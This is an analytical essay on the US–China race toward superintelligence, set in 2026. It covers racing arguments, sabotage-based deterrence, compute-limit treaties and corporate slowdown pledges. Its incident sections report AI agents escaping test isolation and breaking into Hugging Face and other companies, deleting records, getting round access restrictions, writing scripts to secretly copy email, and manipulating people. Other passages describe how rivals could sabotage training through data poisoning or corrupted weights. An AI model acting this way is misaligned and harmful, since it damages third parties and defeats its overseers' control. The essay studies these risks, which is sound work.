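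Katzke and Futerman wrote at the time that most American policymakers wanted only a general technological lead over China. A country can pursue that lead through better chips and wider use of ordinary AI, without racing to build superintelligence.

In November 2026, Amodei favored staying in the AI race while slowing it down. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* quotes him as saying that a halt to AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great, and that it can be built safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

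The small gaps between competitors strengthen this argument. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If one careful company dropped out, it would delay dangerous systems by only a few months and leave one fewer careful developer. A company at the frontier can also study the most capable models early, show competitors that a precaution is practical, and get governments to listen. A company two years behind can do much less of this.

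*Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reproduces a list by the critic Nathan Calvin, according to which Anthropic has commented that "you can't do safety from second place". Calvin also lists reasons for doubt: Anthropic has made deals for $500 billion of computing power, spends heavily on using AI to speed up its own research, and has dropped a commitment to slow or stop unilaterally if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Amodei answered with a list of costly choices, including delaying one of its models, strictly filtering biological information and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Both lists can be accurate, because a company may take more precautions than its competitors and still make all of them go faster.

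Short leads also limit how careful the front-runner can be. Amodei announced that Anthropic was delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks, to improve its security and alignment (how well its behaviour fits what people intend). Six weeks would use up nearly half of a three-month lead. A pause anything like the sixteen months in Bostrom's plan would need competitors to slow down too.

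### Whether winning would defeat itself

Katzke and Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, the two assumptions behind a race, that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that governments know it. They argue that these assumptions make racing extremely dangerous. A rival might go to war to stop the project. If it didn't, the developers might lose control of the superintelligence, and if they kept control, they might have enough power to end democracy at home.

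These are successive barriers, so moderate risks add up. If, for illustration, the chance of war is 10%, of losing control 30% and of a seizure of power 20%, a country on course to win has only about a 50% chance of getting past all three. A supporter of racing could argue that this is better than certain defeat, but Katzke and Futerman think the alternative to racing is an agreement, whose prospects depend on whether states can verify it.

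A nuclear-armed rival might attack the data centres if it thought it could keep the war limited. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about a race to transformative AI in which runners-up regularly resorted to direct military conflict. But players in a game do not risk their own cities, and real governments have been more cautious. The United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but did not attack it. The case is only partly comparable, since a Chinese bomb did not threaten the United States with complete domination.

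Extra secrecy would not necessarily help. If the United States moved its project into a few heavily guarded sites to keep out spies, an enemy would need to destroy fewer sites to stop it.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) see the threat of attack as a reason for hope. They expect rivals to sabotage any state's bid for dominance through AI, and call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. A rival would have reason to act whether it expected the project to succeed or to escape control. Since every government can foresee this, none should expect to complete such a project.

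A government might begin by spying on a rival's AI developers, then have insiders or hackers quietly spoil a training run. If that failed, it could openly attack a data centre's cooling or power supply and, as a last resort, use missiles. An underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and still not keep out insiders and hackers. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), or deterrence by the threat of such sabotage, is already the default. To keep it stable, they want states to explain in advance what they would attack and when, build large data centres far from cities, and accept inspections that distinguish a bid for superintelligence from everyday AI services.

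If rivals would sabotage any project that came close to superintelligence, racing to a monopoly is futile, because a country can get only as far as its rivals allow. But the analogy with nuclear deterrence is imperfect, because nuclear retaliation follows an attack that is hard to mistake, while sabotage has to come before the AI is finished, when rivals can only guess how close it is. Suppose a government thinks that defeat by superintelligence would be as bad as nuclear war, and that sabotage would certainly stop the project but carries a 10% risk of nuclear war. It should sabotage the project once it thinks the project has more than a 10% chance of defeating it. A developer that puts this chance at 2% may carry on without realising that its rival puts it at 15%.

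Covert sabotage is less likely to start a war, but it is a poor deterrent. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training is unpredictable even without attacks, which helps a saboteur hide, but a developer that blames an ordinary fault will try again. The suggested methods include poisoning training data and corrupting a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. If the developer failed to notice and used the model anyway, the saboteur might have caused the loss of control it feared. Researchers would keep what they had learned even if their data centre were destroyed, so sabotage would usually only delay a project, and Hendrycks and colleagues do not intend the stand-off to last for decades.

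### Too much control or too little

A developer that did control a superintelligence would be a danger to its own country. Katzke and Futerman argue that a system able to overpower foreign armies would also give the few people in charge of it a decisive advantage over their fellow citizens, making a coup much easier. The American nuclear monopoly did not have this effect, but nuclear weapons are of little use for running a country. An AI that replaced soldiers and officials would remove people who might refuse an illegal order. The AI would then have to refuse such orders, so developers would need to settle which principles override its owners' instructions. Katzke and Futerman doubt that anyone could do this properly in a secret, hurried project.

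The risk that a democracy's project would end in despotism is a good reason to care how it builds superintelligence, but a weaker reason for it not to build it first. Katzke and Futerman agree that a world led by a democratic United States would be better than one led by China or Russia. Someone who thinks an American project has a 20% chance of ending in despotism, and a Chinese project a 90% chance, would still prefer the American one to win.

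Loss of control is a more basic objection because it would defeat the purpose of winning, whichever government won. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely it is in general, but they argue that it is worse and more likely if superintelligence gives a decisive advantage. It is worse because an AI that could defeat every army would be very hard for its own country to stop. It is more likely because such an advantage requires very fast progress, which would leave researchers little time to develop new methods of control.

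Hendrycks and colleagues describe how progress might become that fast. Suppose a company builds one AI that can do world-class AI research at 100 times human speed, and makes 10,000 copies. If the copies speed up progress only tenfold, a decade of development takes one year. A developer that reached this point six months before its rival would gain five years' worth of progress. That could make a small lead decisive, but the developer's safety researchers would have only six months for work that might otherwise take them five years. Hendrycks and colleagues think that if people let such a process run at full speed, losing control is "highly likely and the default".

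One objection is that a country might gain a decisive advantage gradually, without a dangerous jump. Katzke and Futerman reply that its rivals would foresee this and intervene, and that knowledge would spread across borders in the meantime. This is plausible if the lead grows over ten years, but less so if it grows over two. AI might also speed up safety research, as Bostrom expects. That would help a developer willing to use the AI for safety work, but a race gives developers a reason to spend the same effort on capability.

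Progress has sped up, but by far less than tenfold. In November 2026 the nonprofit METR, which tests AI systems, estimated from Anthropic's internal data and interviews that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by thezvi, gives METR's estimate of the effect on AI research as about 1.9 times, and possibly up to 3. At double speed, a six-month lead is worth a year of progress at the earlier pace, which may be valuable but falls far short of world domination.

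### What happened in 2026

During a test of their hacking ability in July 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*, the agents communicated through unauthorised channels, ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and gained complete access to one. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model.

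The break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not notice unusual activity on its own side until 19 July. OpenAI had lost control in the sense that for days it did not know there was anything to stop. The agents did not escape permanently, and OpenAI described their actions as an unintended by-product of trying to pass the test. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, quoted in Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, says the agents also took over a large part of OpenAI's computing infrastructure.

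Other leading developers had similar problems. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations. Meta's Muse hacked another company during a test that mistakenly allowed internet access, and Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May. If each of Anthropic's three breaches came from a single run, the rate was about one in 47,000 runs, and a million runs at that rate would produce about 21 breaches.

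Anthropic's test environments also had internet access by mistake. Calvin notes that the company told Congress the breaches were best understood as a result of this mistake, and later retracted the statement. The mistake explains how the models could reach real systems but only partly explains what they did there. According to Hindustan Times, Claude Opus 4.7 found a real business whose name resembled its fictional target's, downloaded user data and deleted records. Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software that real systems installed. In two other cases the models showed some restraint. One read personal information only after its attempts to abort had failed, and another backed off after compromising unrelated accounts.

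These incidents arose in hacking tests, where developers asked for aggressive behaviour, but models have also overstepped in ordinary work. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, October 2026) describes Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website and getting round restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. Anthropic considers these cases much less severe and says their effects were minimal. In late September OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns, saying that it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. In November it disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though the agent never ran them. OpenAI suspected, but was not sure, that the cause was safety training meant to help models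 resist malicious instructions.

Anthropic still rates the danger of catastrophe from misalignment, meaning AI whose aims or behaviour differ from what its developers intend, as low. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, explains that the company had rated the danger "very low" until the incidents made it less certain. Anthropic kept the "low" rating three weeks later in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5. It gave Mythos 5.2 the same rating in November, and thezvi, who often criticises the company, tentatively agreed.

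The rating applies to these models, not to superintelligence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues in part that the company's models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly. It acknowledges that they may be better at this, and may recognise tests more often, than Anthropic believes, and that abilities and tendencies may change suddenly as models grow. A system capable enough to win a race for military dominance would probably also be good at deception, so that part of the argument would not apply to it.

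Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, thinks there is a more than 10% chance that AI will kill everyone within the next decade. He wrote that the company does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and is "not clearly on track" to get one. A 10% risk is more than 30,000 times the three-in-a-million risk of igniting the atmosphere that, according to Hendrycks and colleagues, the physicist Arthur Compton set as acceptable.

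### How much better a careful developer would be

It is hard to tell from these incidents which companies are better at keeping control. Anthropic has a reputation for caution, but its models still broke into real systems. The UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 cases of models using social engineering (manipulating people to achieve a goal), 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Comparing their rates would require knowing how often the institute tested each model.

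Companies that search harder for incidents also find more of them. Anthropic reviewed its own past tests, whereas Google disclosed its breaches after an inquiry from the *Wall Street Journal*. A company with no reported incidents may be careful or lucky, or it may not have looked. ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic could be investigating tens of thousands of security breaches by their agents, but does not say how serious they are or how many will turn out to be real.

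Even less is known about the Chinese developers whom Americans most want to beat. In December 2025, researchers working with Alibaba's ROME model reported that its agents had tried to mine cryptocurrency and open hidden connections to outside servers without permission. American companies have found similar behaviour, and the researchers chose to disclose theirs. One case cannot show that Chinese developers are as careful as American ones, but this one does not support the assumption that they are much less careful.

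The size of the difference matters because haste can easily cancel it. In the example at the start, suppose both sides have the same chance of losing control, and racing raises the careful side's chance of winning from 40% to 80%. If the chance of losing control is 10% without a race, racing reduces the total risk as long as haste doesn't raise that chance above about 24%. If the chance is 50% without a race, the limit is about 58%. Nobody can measure the chance of losing control of a superintelligence to within eight percentage points, or say how much losing a year of preparation would add to it.

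A careful developer probably has an advantage when a problem has a known remedy. It can isolate its tests properly, watch its agents and investigate what they did, and most of the failures of 2026 were partly due to such problems. Superintelligence is different if, as Hubinger says, nobody has a plan for aligning it. The careful developer might then be safer mainly because it would be willing to stop, as Amodei says Anthropic would. But a developer that stops does not win the race, and the benefit of its caution would be lost unless its rivals stopped too.

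## Whether AI can be prevented as a single discovery can

Szilard tried to prevent the atomic bomb by keeping one measurement, a single number, out of print. Only a few laboratories could make the measurement, and hardly anyone outside physics would have missed the paper. The biologists who oppose mirror life have similar advantages. People trying to prevent AI lack most of these, but training a leading model takes more than a laboratory bench, which makes it easier to prevent than Szilard's experiment in that respect.

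### No moment of discovery

An experiment can settle whether a splitting nucleus releases enough neutrons for a chain reaction, but AI has no comparable test. Developers train each model with more computing power and better methods than the last, and each is somewhat more capable. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, have drafted a treaty to do so in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They concede that nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and that no reliable method can predict when one will appear.

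It is therefore hard to agree on where to stop. Suppose each of the next ten models has a 3% chance of escaping control. Each developer can truthfully say its own model adds little risk, but together the ten carry a 26% risk. Governments could set a limit in advance, but any limit would be partly arbitrary, and a company just below it could always argue for raising it slightly.

Gradual progress gives people more warning than a single discovery does. The first mirror bacterium might be too dangerous to contain. In contrast, the AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did limited damage and frightened their developer into changing its plans. More capable models might be better at hiding such behaviour, so the warnings may not continue.

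Secrecy is also less useful than it was in 1940. *Why a research ban?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, notes that a single 2017 paper started the rapid progress in language models by describing an algorithm that suited commercially available chips. That paper is public. Companies can still withhold newer methods, but their rivals start with a great deal of published knowledge.

### Who could build it, and what they would give up

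Scher and colleagues estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier research. That is few enough for governments to keep track of, but far more than Szilard had to persuade. The companies that employ them are also close in capability. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. He heads one of the competing companies, but Scher and colleagues had already put the gap at about six months. Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their models for anyone to download, so these figures are also a rough guide to how soon open models follow closed ones, though the best Chinese model at a given time may not be open. Once people have downloaded a model, no government can recall every copy.

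AI now does some of the research. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Claude writes more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's systems. That figure comes from Anthropic and doesn't show who chose the experiments or how much the code mattered. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. This estimate is more informative, though it also relied on company data. If AI takes over more of the work, inspectors will learn less from tracking skilled people, because a small group with a capable model and enough chips could do what once took a large laboratory.

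Chemists can make mirror-image drugs without anyone making a mirror bacterium, but useful AI is hard to separate from dangerous AI. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their own restricted environments. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the agents found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used tool for compressing data, that would have let attackers run their own code on other people's systems. Brotli's maintainers have since issued corrected versions. An agent that can find such flaws is valuable for repairing software, but the same skill makes it dangerous if it escapes.

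A ban would also put a great deal of money at risk. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public in November 2026, the largest such sale in history. That is investment rather than revenue, but it shows how much people will pay for a share in future models. *If Anyone Builds It* replies that a ban could be narrow. People could keep today's chatbots and self-driving cars, and governments could make exceptions for medical AI that was not dangerously general. A narrow ban would spare users most of the loss, but not investors, because they have paid for better models than today's.

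### Chips and power

The best hope for prevention is that training frontier AI takes thousands of specialised chips, housed in large buildings that use a lot of electricity. Few factories can make these chips, so governments can track each chip from the time it is made. Governments can also look for unusual power consumption and send inspectors. In terms of Bostrom's thought experiment, frontier AI is currently more like a bomb that needs enriched uranium than one made of glass and a battery.

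The MIRI draft would ban any training run that uses more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. The higher limit is low enough to have ruled out R1, an open model that DeepSeek released in early 2025 and trained with about four times as many operations. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility.

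By a rough calculation that assumes an H100 does 10^15 useful operations a second, a hidden group of 16 would need only a week to reach the level that requires approval, but about two years to reach the banned level. Ten such groups working together could reach the banned level in about ten weeks, so inspectors would have to find most of the chips. Scher and colleagues want intelligence agencies to search for existing chips as well as tracking new ones. If governments merely asked owners to declare their chips, the United States and China would each assume that the other was hiding some.

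Governments already use chips as a point of control. In November 2026 the United States began requiring licences to ship advanced AI chips to five countries, including Singapore and Malaysia, to stop Chinese companies from using them in data centres there. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that American companies are exempt and that China threatened countermeasures. The rule relies on some of the tracking that a treaty would need, but it is meant to keep the United States ahead. A treaty would require both China and the United States to let foreigners inspect their chips.

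### How better algorithms weaken the limits

Counting chips works only while dangerous AI needs a lot of them. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls threefold each year. The estimate comes from a 2024 study of language models by Ho and colleagues, who found that the requirement halves about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of five to fourteen months. That is a yearly fall of between about 1.8-fold and 5.3-fold. This is how long the hidden group of 16 chips would take to match a model that needs 10^24 operations today:

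| Yearly fall in computing needed | Today | After 2 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | 2 years | 7 months | 10 weeks |
| 3-fold | 2 years | 11 weeks | 9 days |
| 5.3-fold | 2 years | 26 days | 1 day |

Even the slowest rate would seriously weaken the limits within a few years. Governments could keep lowering the limits, but they would eventually have to monitor ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and think it would be wrong.

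An average rate can also hide sudden jumps. Ho estimates that the transformer, the design in the 2017 paper, alone cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years' progress at the usual rate. Inspectors could foresee steady progress but might get no warning of another jump like that. Algorithms may also improve faster or slower in future than they have on average. AI that does research might speed up their progress, while a treaty that removed the funding and the large experiments would probably slow it down.

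### Stopping

Stopping, slowing and pausing before deployment place very different demands on developers. A developer that stops doesn't train models more capable than the ones it has, perhaps for decades. One that slows down still trains them, but later or less often. One that pauses before deployment can train a model on schedule but delays its release. Companies often delay releases, but this doesn't show that every country could stop training for thirty years, nor does the difficulty of enforcing such a ban show that a company couldn't wait two months to release a model.

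The MIRI draft proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt the development of superintelligence. The two countries would initially be the only members of its executive council, and each would check the other's compliance itself. Scher and colleagues think that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if only the two countries paused, someone else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. The coalition would therefore offer other countries security and access to permitted AI, restrict chip exports to those that refused, and use sanctions or stronger measures against anyone who tried to build superintelligence. The halt would last until researchers had a several-year record of solving alignment problems and had agreed on methods for aligning superintelligence.

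It would also restrict research, because better algorithms would otherwise undo the limits on computing. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend such a ban on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. They compare secret AI research to enriching uranium in a garage. They think making it illegal to publish clever new algorithms would deter perhaps 99.9% of people and nearly all companies, leaving the rest to the police and intelligence agencies.

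Just 0.1% of 30,000 people with the right skills is 30 people, and the 2017 paper had eight authors. But those eight tested their ideas on a large company's chips, which people in hiding would not have. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that no law can stop scientists from thinking, and claim only that research would slow down "immensely". That could be enough, because if algorithms improved at a tenth of their present rate, the weakening that the table shows over four years would take forty. So even the research ban is a way to delay the discovery.

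The obvious objection to such a ban is that governments would need dangerous police powers to track researchers, interview them, and punish them for publishing ideas. Scher and colleagues admit the danger but think the alternative is worse, because without a ban a handful of people might control an obedient superintelligence. Their argument is persuasive only to people who expect superintelligence fairly soon. Someone who thinks it is fifty years away would be accepting these powers decades before the tyranny they are meant to prevent could arise.

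A country could also abandon the treaty openly. Since it would still have its chips, it might finish a superintelligence before others could stop it. If the coalition destroyed the chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more. Scher and colleagues chose to keep the chips so that people could continue using existing AI. This makes the treaty easier to sign but leaves less time to respond if someone breaks it.

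They also consider waiting to halt until the danger is clearer. They reply that once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control who runs it as well as who trains new ones, and running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. A model that can do much of AI research poses the same problem, since it could find better algorithms that weaken the limits. This is a good argument against relying on Bostrom's plan to build AGI quickly and then pause. It also counts against the draft treaty as time passes, because Scher and colleagues thought the treaty would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it at once, and AI has since taken on more of the research.

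They accept that no government is willing to sign the treaty yet, and suggest working towards it in stages. In their view, leaders would act if they understood that the risk of extinction might be as high as 10%. But a leader can accept that figure and still prefer to race if he thinks a rival would ignore the treaty.

### Slowing down

Slowing AI development requires less than preventing it. Grace counts a general fall in funding, a shift of researchers from dangerous projects to safer ones, and a halt to one category of work until its developers can show that it is safe as forms of slowing down. Funders, journals, chipmakers and individual scientists could each contribute without a treaty. She also complains that people who worry about AI apply a double standard. They have spent years on the extraordinarily ambitious project of designing a safe superintelligence, yet they dismiss persuading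 others to slow down because it sounds too hard.

She thinks people exaggerate how much coordination it would take. People everywhere avoid eating sand without any agreement, because they know it would do them no good. Almost nobody wears Victorian clothes in the street, not even people who find them more attractive, because it would look odd. If developers came to believe that a superintelligence would probably kill them, they would avoid building one for the same reason people avoid eating sand, without needing a treaty.

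Preventing AI depends heavily on what developers believe. People agree about the danger in the sand case, but AI researchers disagree widely about the danger of superintelligence, and the most optimistic of them could build it and so decide for everyone. Social pressure does not need complete agreement and may work within a field whose members know each other, but it would be less effective against a secret government project. Grace's examples of technologies that people held back, such as vaccines and human cloning, are good evidence that slowing AI is possible, but weaker evidence that a ban would hold everywhere.

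In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It asks the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI research. It says that the world may need the option to buy time but does not yet have the tools, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. It does not ask for a pause, which makes it easier to support, since people can want the ability to slow down without agreeing on when to use it.

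Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further in September by calling for slower progress so that work on preventing risks could keep up. He promised that progress would "still seem fast". His three steps were to give outside evaluators access inside companies, to have democratic governments and the industry regulate the pace together, and to coordinate with China on safety while keeping export controls. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that the other leading companies endorsed a slower pace within hours.

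His second essay, in November, was more specific. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarises its proposals for a law, including a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model could help to develop the next one, except in safety work. If AI could otherwise build its own successor every month, a 90-day wait would limit it to about four rounds a year. The rule would have little effect when models are six months apart, since developers could keep using the old model while they waited, but it would matter a great deal if AI began to improve itself quickly. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version, which would allow up to 26 rounds a year.

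Amodei would also let regulators block models that pass certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety. He prefers this to a limit on computing power. Unlike a capability limit, a computing limit becomes less meaningful as algorithms improve, but inspectors can measure computing before training is finished. Developers can test a model's capabilities fully only after they have built it, when it may already be dangerous. Governments could use both, with a computing limit to decide which projects need testing. Amodei proposes no specific levels, so it is hard to say how much his rule would slow developers down.

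OpenAI's leaders proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, which companies could pass only after proving their safeguards work. They warned that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond human understanding. Their plan comes closer to a proposal to stop, since some limits might never be safe to pass, but the limits would be flexible and companies could keep advancing in the meantime.

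### Critics and refusals

Some critics think these plans favor established companies too much. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. According to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), he argued that large companies can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, while businesses that make many small custom models cannot. Amodei's law would exempt smaller companies, which partly answers this objection. But the exemption becomes riskier as better algorithms allow smaller companies to build more capable models. Brivael Le Pogam, who cofounded an AI video company, objected that Amodei has a plan for aligning AI but not for aligning the officials who would control it.

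Others think the plans are too weak. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi argues that Anthropic tries to set a good example by competing at the frontier, which encourages others to copy its precautions but also to race to superintelligence. He thinks this is a bad trade because he considers even Anthropic's best practices "woefully inadequate". Whether his criticism holds depends on how hard alignment is. A few extra months could matter a lot if careful engineering can make superintelligence safe, as Amodei believes, but would mostly delay the disaster if nobody knows how to make it safe.

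The American government has refused to slow down. At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump acknowledged that superintelligence, his name for AI in general, has "some bad elements" that need careful management. But he said the United States opposed "anything to control or stifle" it and would not let that happen, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Xi seems more open to an agreement, having called for international cooperation and offered developing countries open-source AI, but a treaty like MIRI's would require China to stop training more capable models to give away.

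### Pauses and talks so far

Companies have shown that they can pause briefly. OpenAI paused frontier training in August, after the Hugging Face break-in, and again in September, when a research model gained limited access to the internet. The second pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, and ended on 1 October, after OpenAI had blocked internet access and repaired the flaws its agents found. The company had a definite problem and could tell when it had fixed it, whereas a halt until superintelligence is safe would have no such clear end.

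Anthropic's delay in training its next model is different because no incident prompted it. The company may extend the delay if its security is not good enough by January. UA.News notes that smaller experiments are continuing, which will make up some of the lost time. Anthropic has also paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. That pause protects the public from misuse of those models, but not from accidents with unreleased ones, like the break-in at Hugging Face.

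Not everyone has slowed down, either. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, warned in September that competition, profit and Trump's opposition stood in the way of a coordinated slowdown. By the end of November, eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, there was no new law to enforce one.

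Six of the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September that covers internal controls and outside audits. At a meeting in December they agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum controls by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. A company could meet all of these targets without slowing the training of its models.

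The United States and China agreed in September to hold regular talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting serious incidents. Before the November summit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two sides to share methods for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). At the summit, Trump and Xi agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). They did not settle their disputes over chips and were due to meet again in Miami in December.

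None of these reported agreements limits training. Scher and colleagues would also begin with transparency and confidence-building measures, so the talks could be the first stage of a plan like theirs. But the talks would be just as useful to two countries that intend to keep racing and want to warn each other about accidents.
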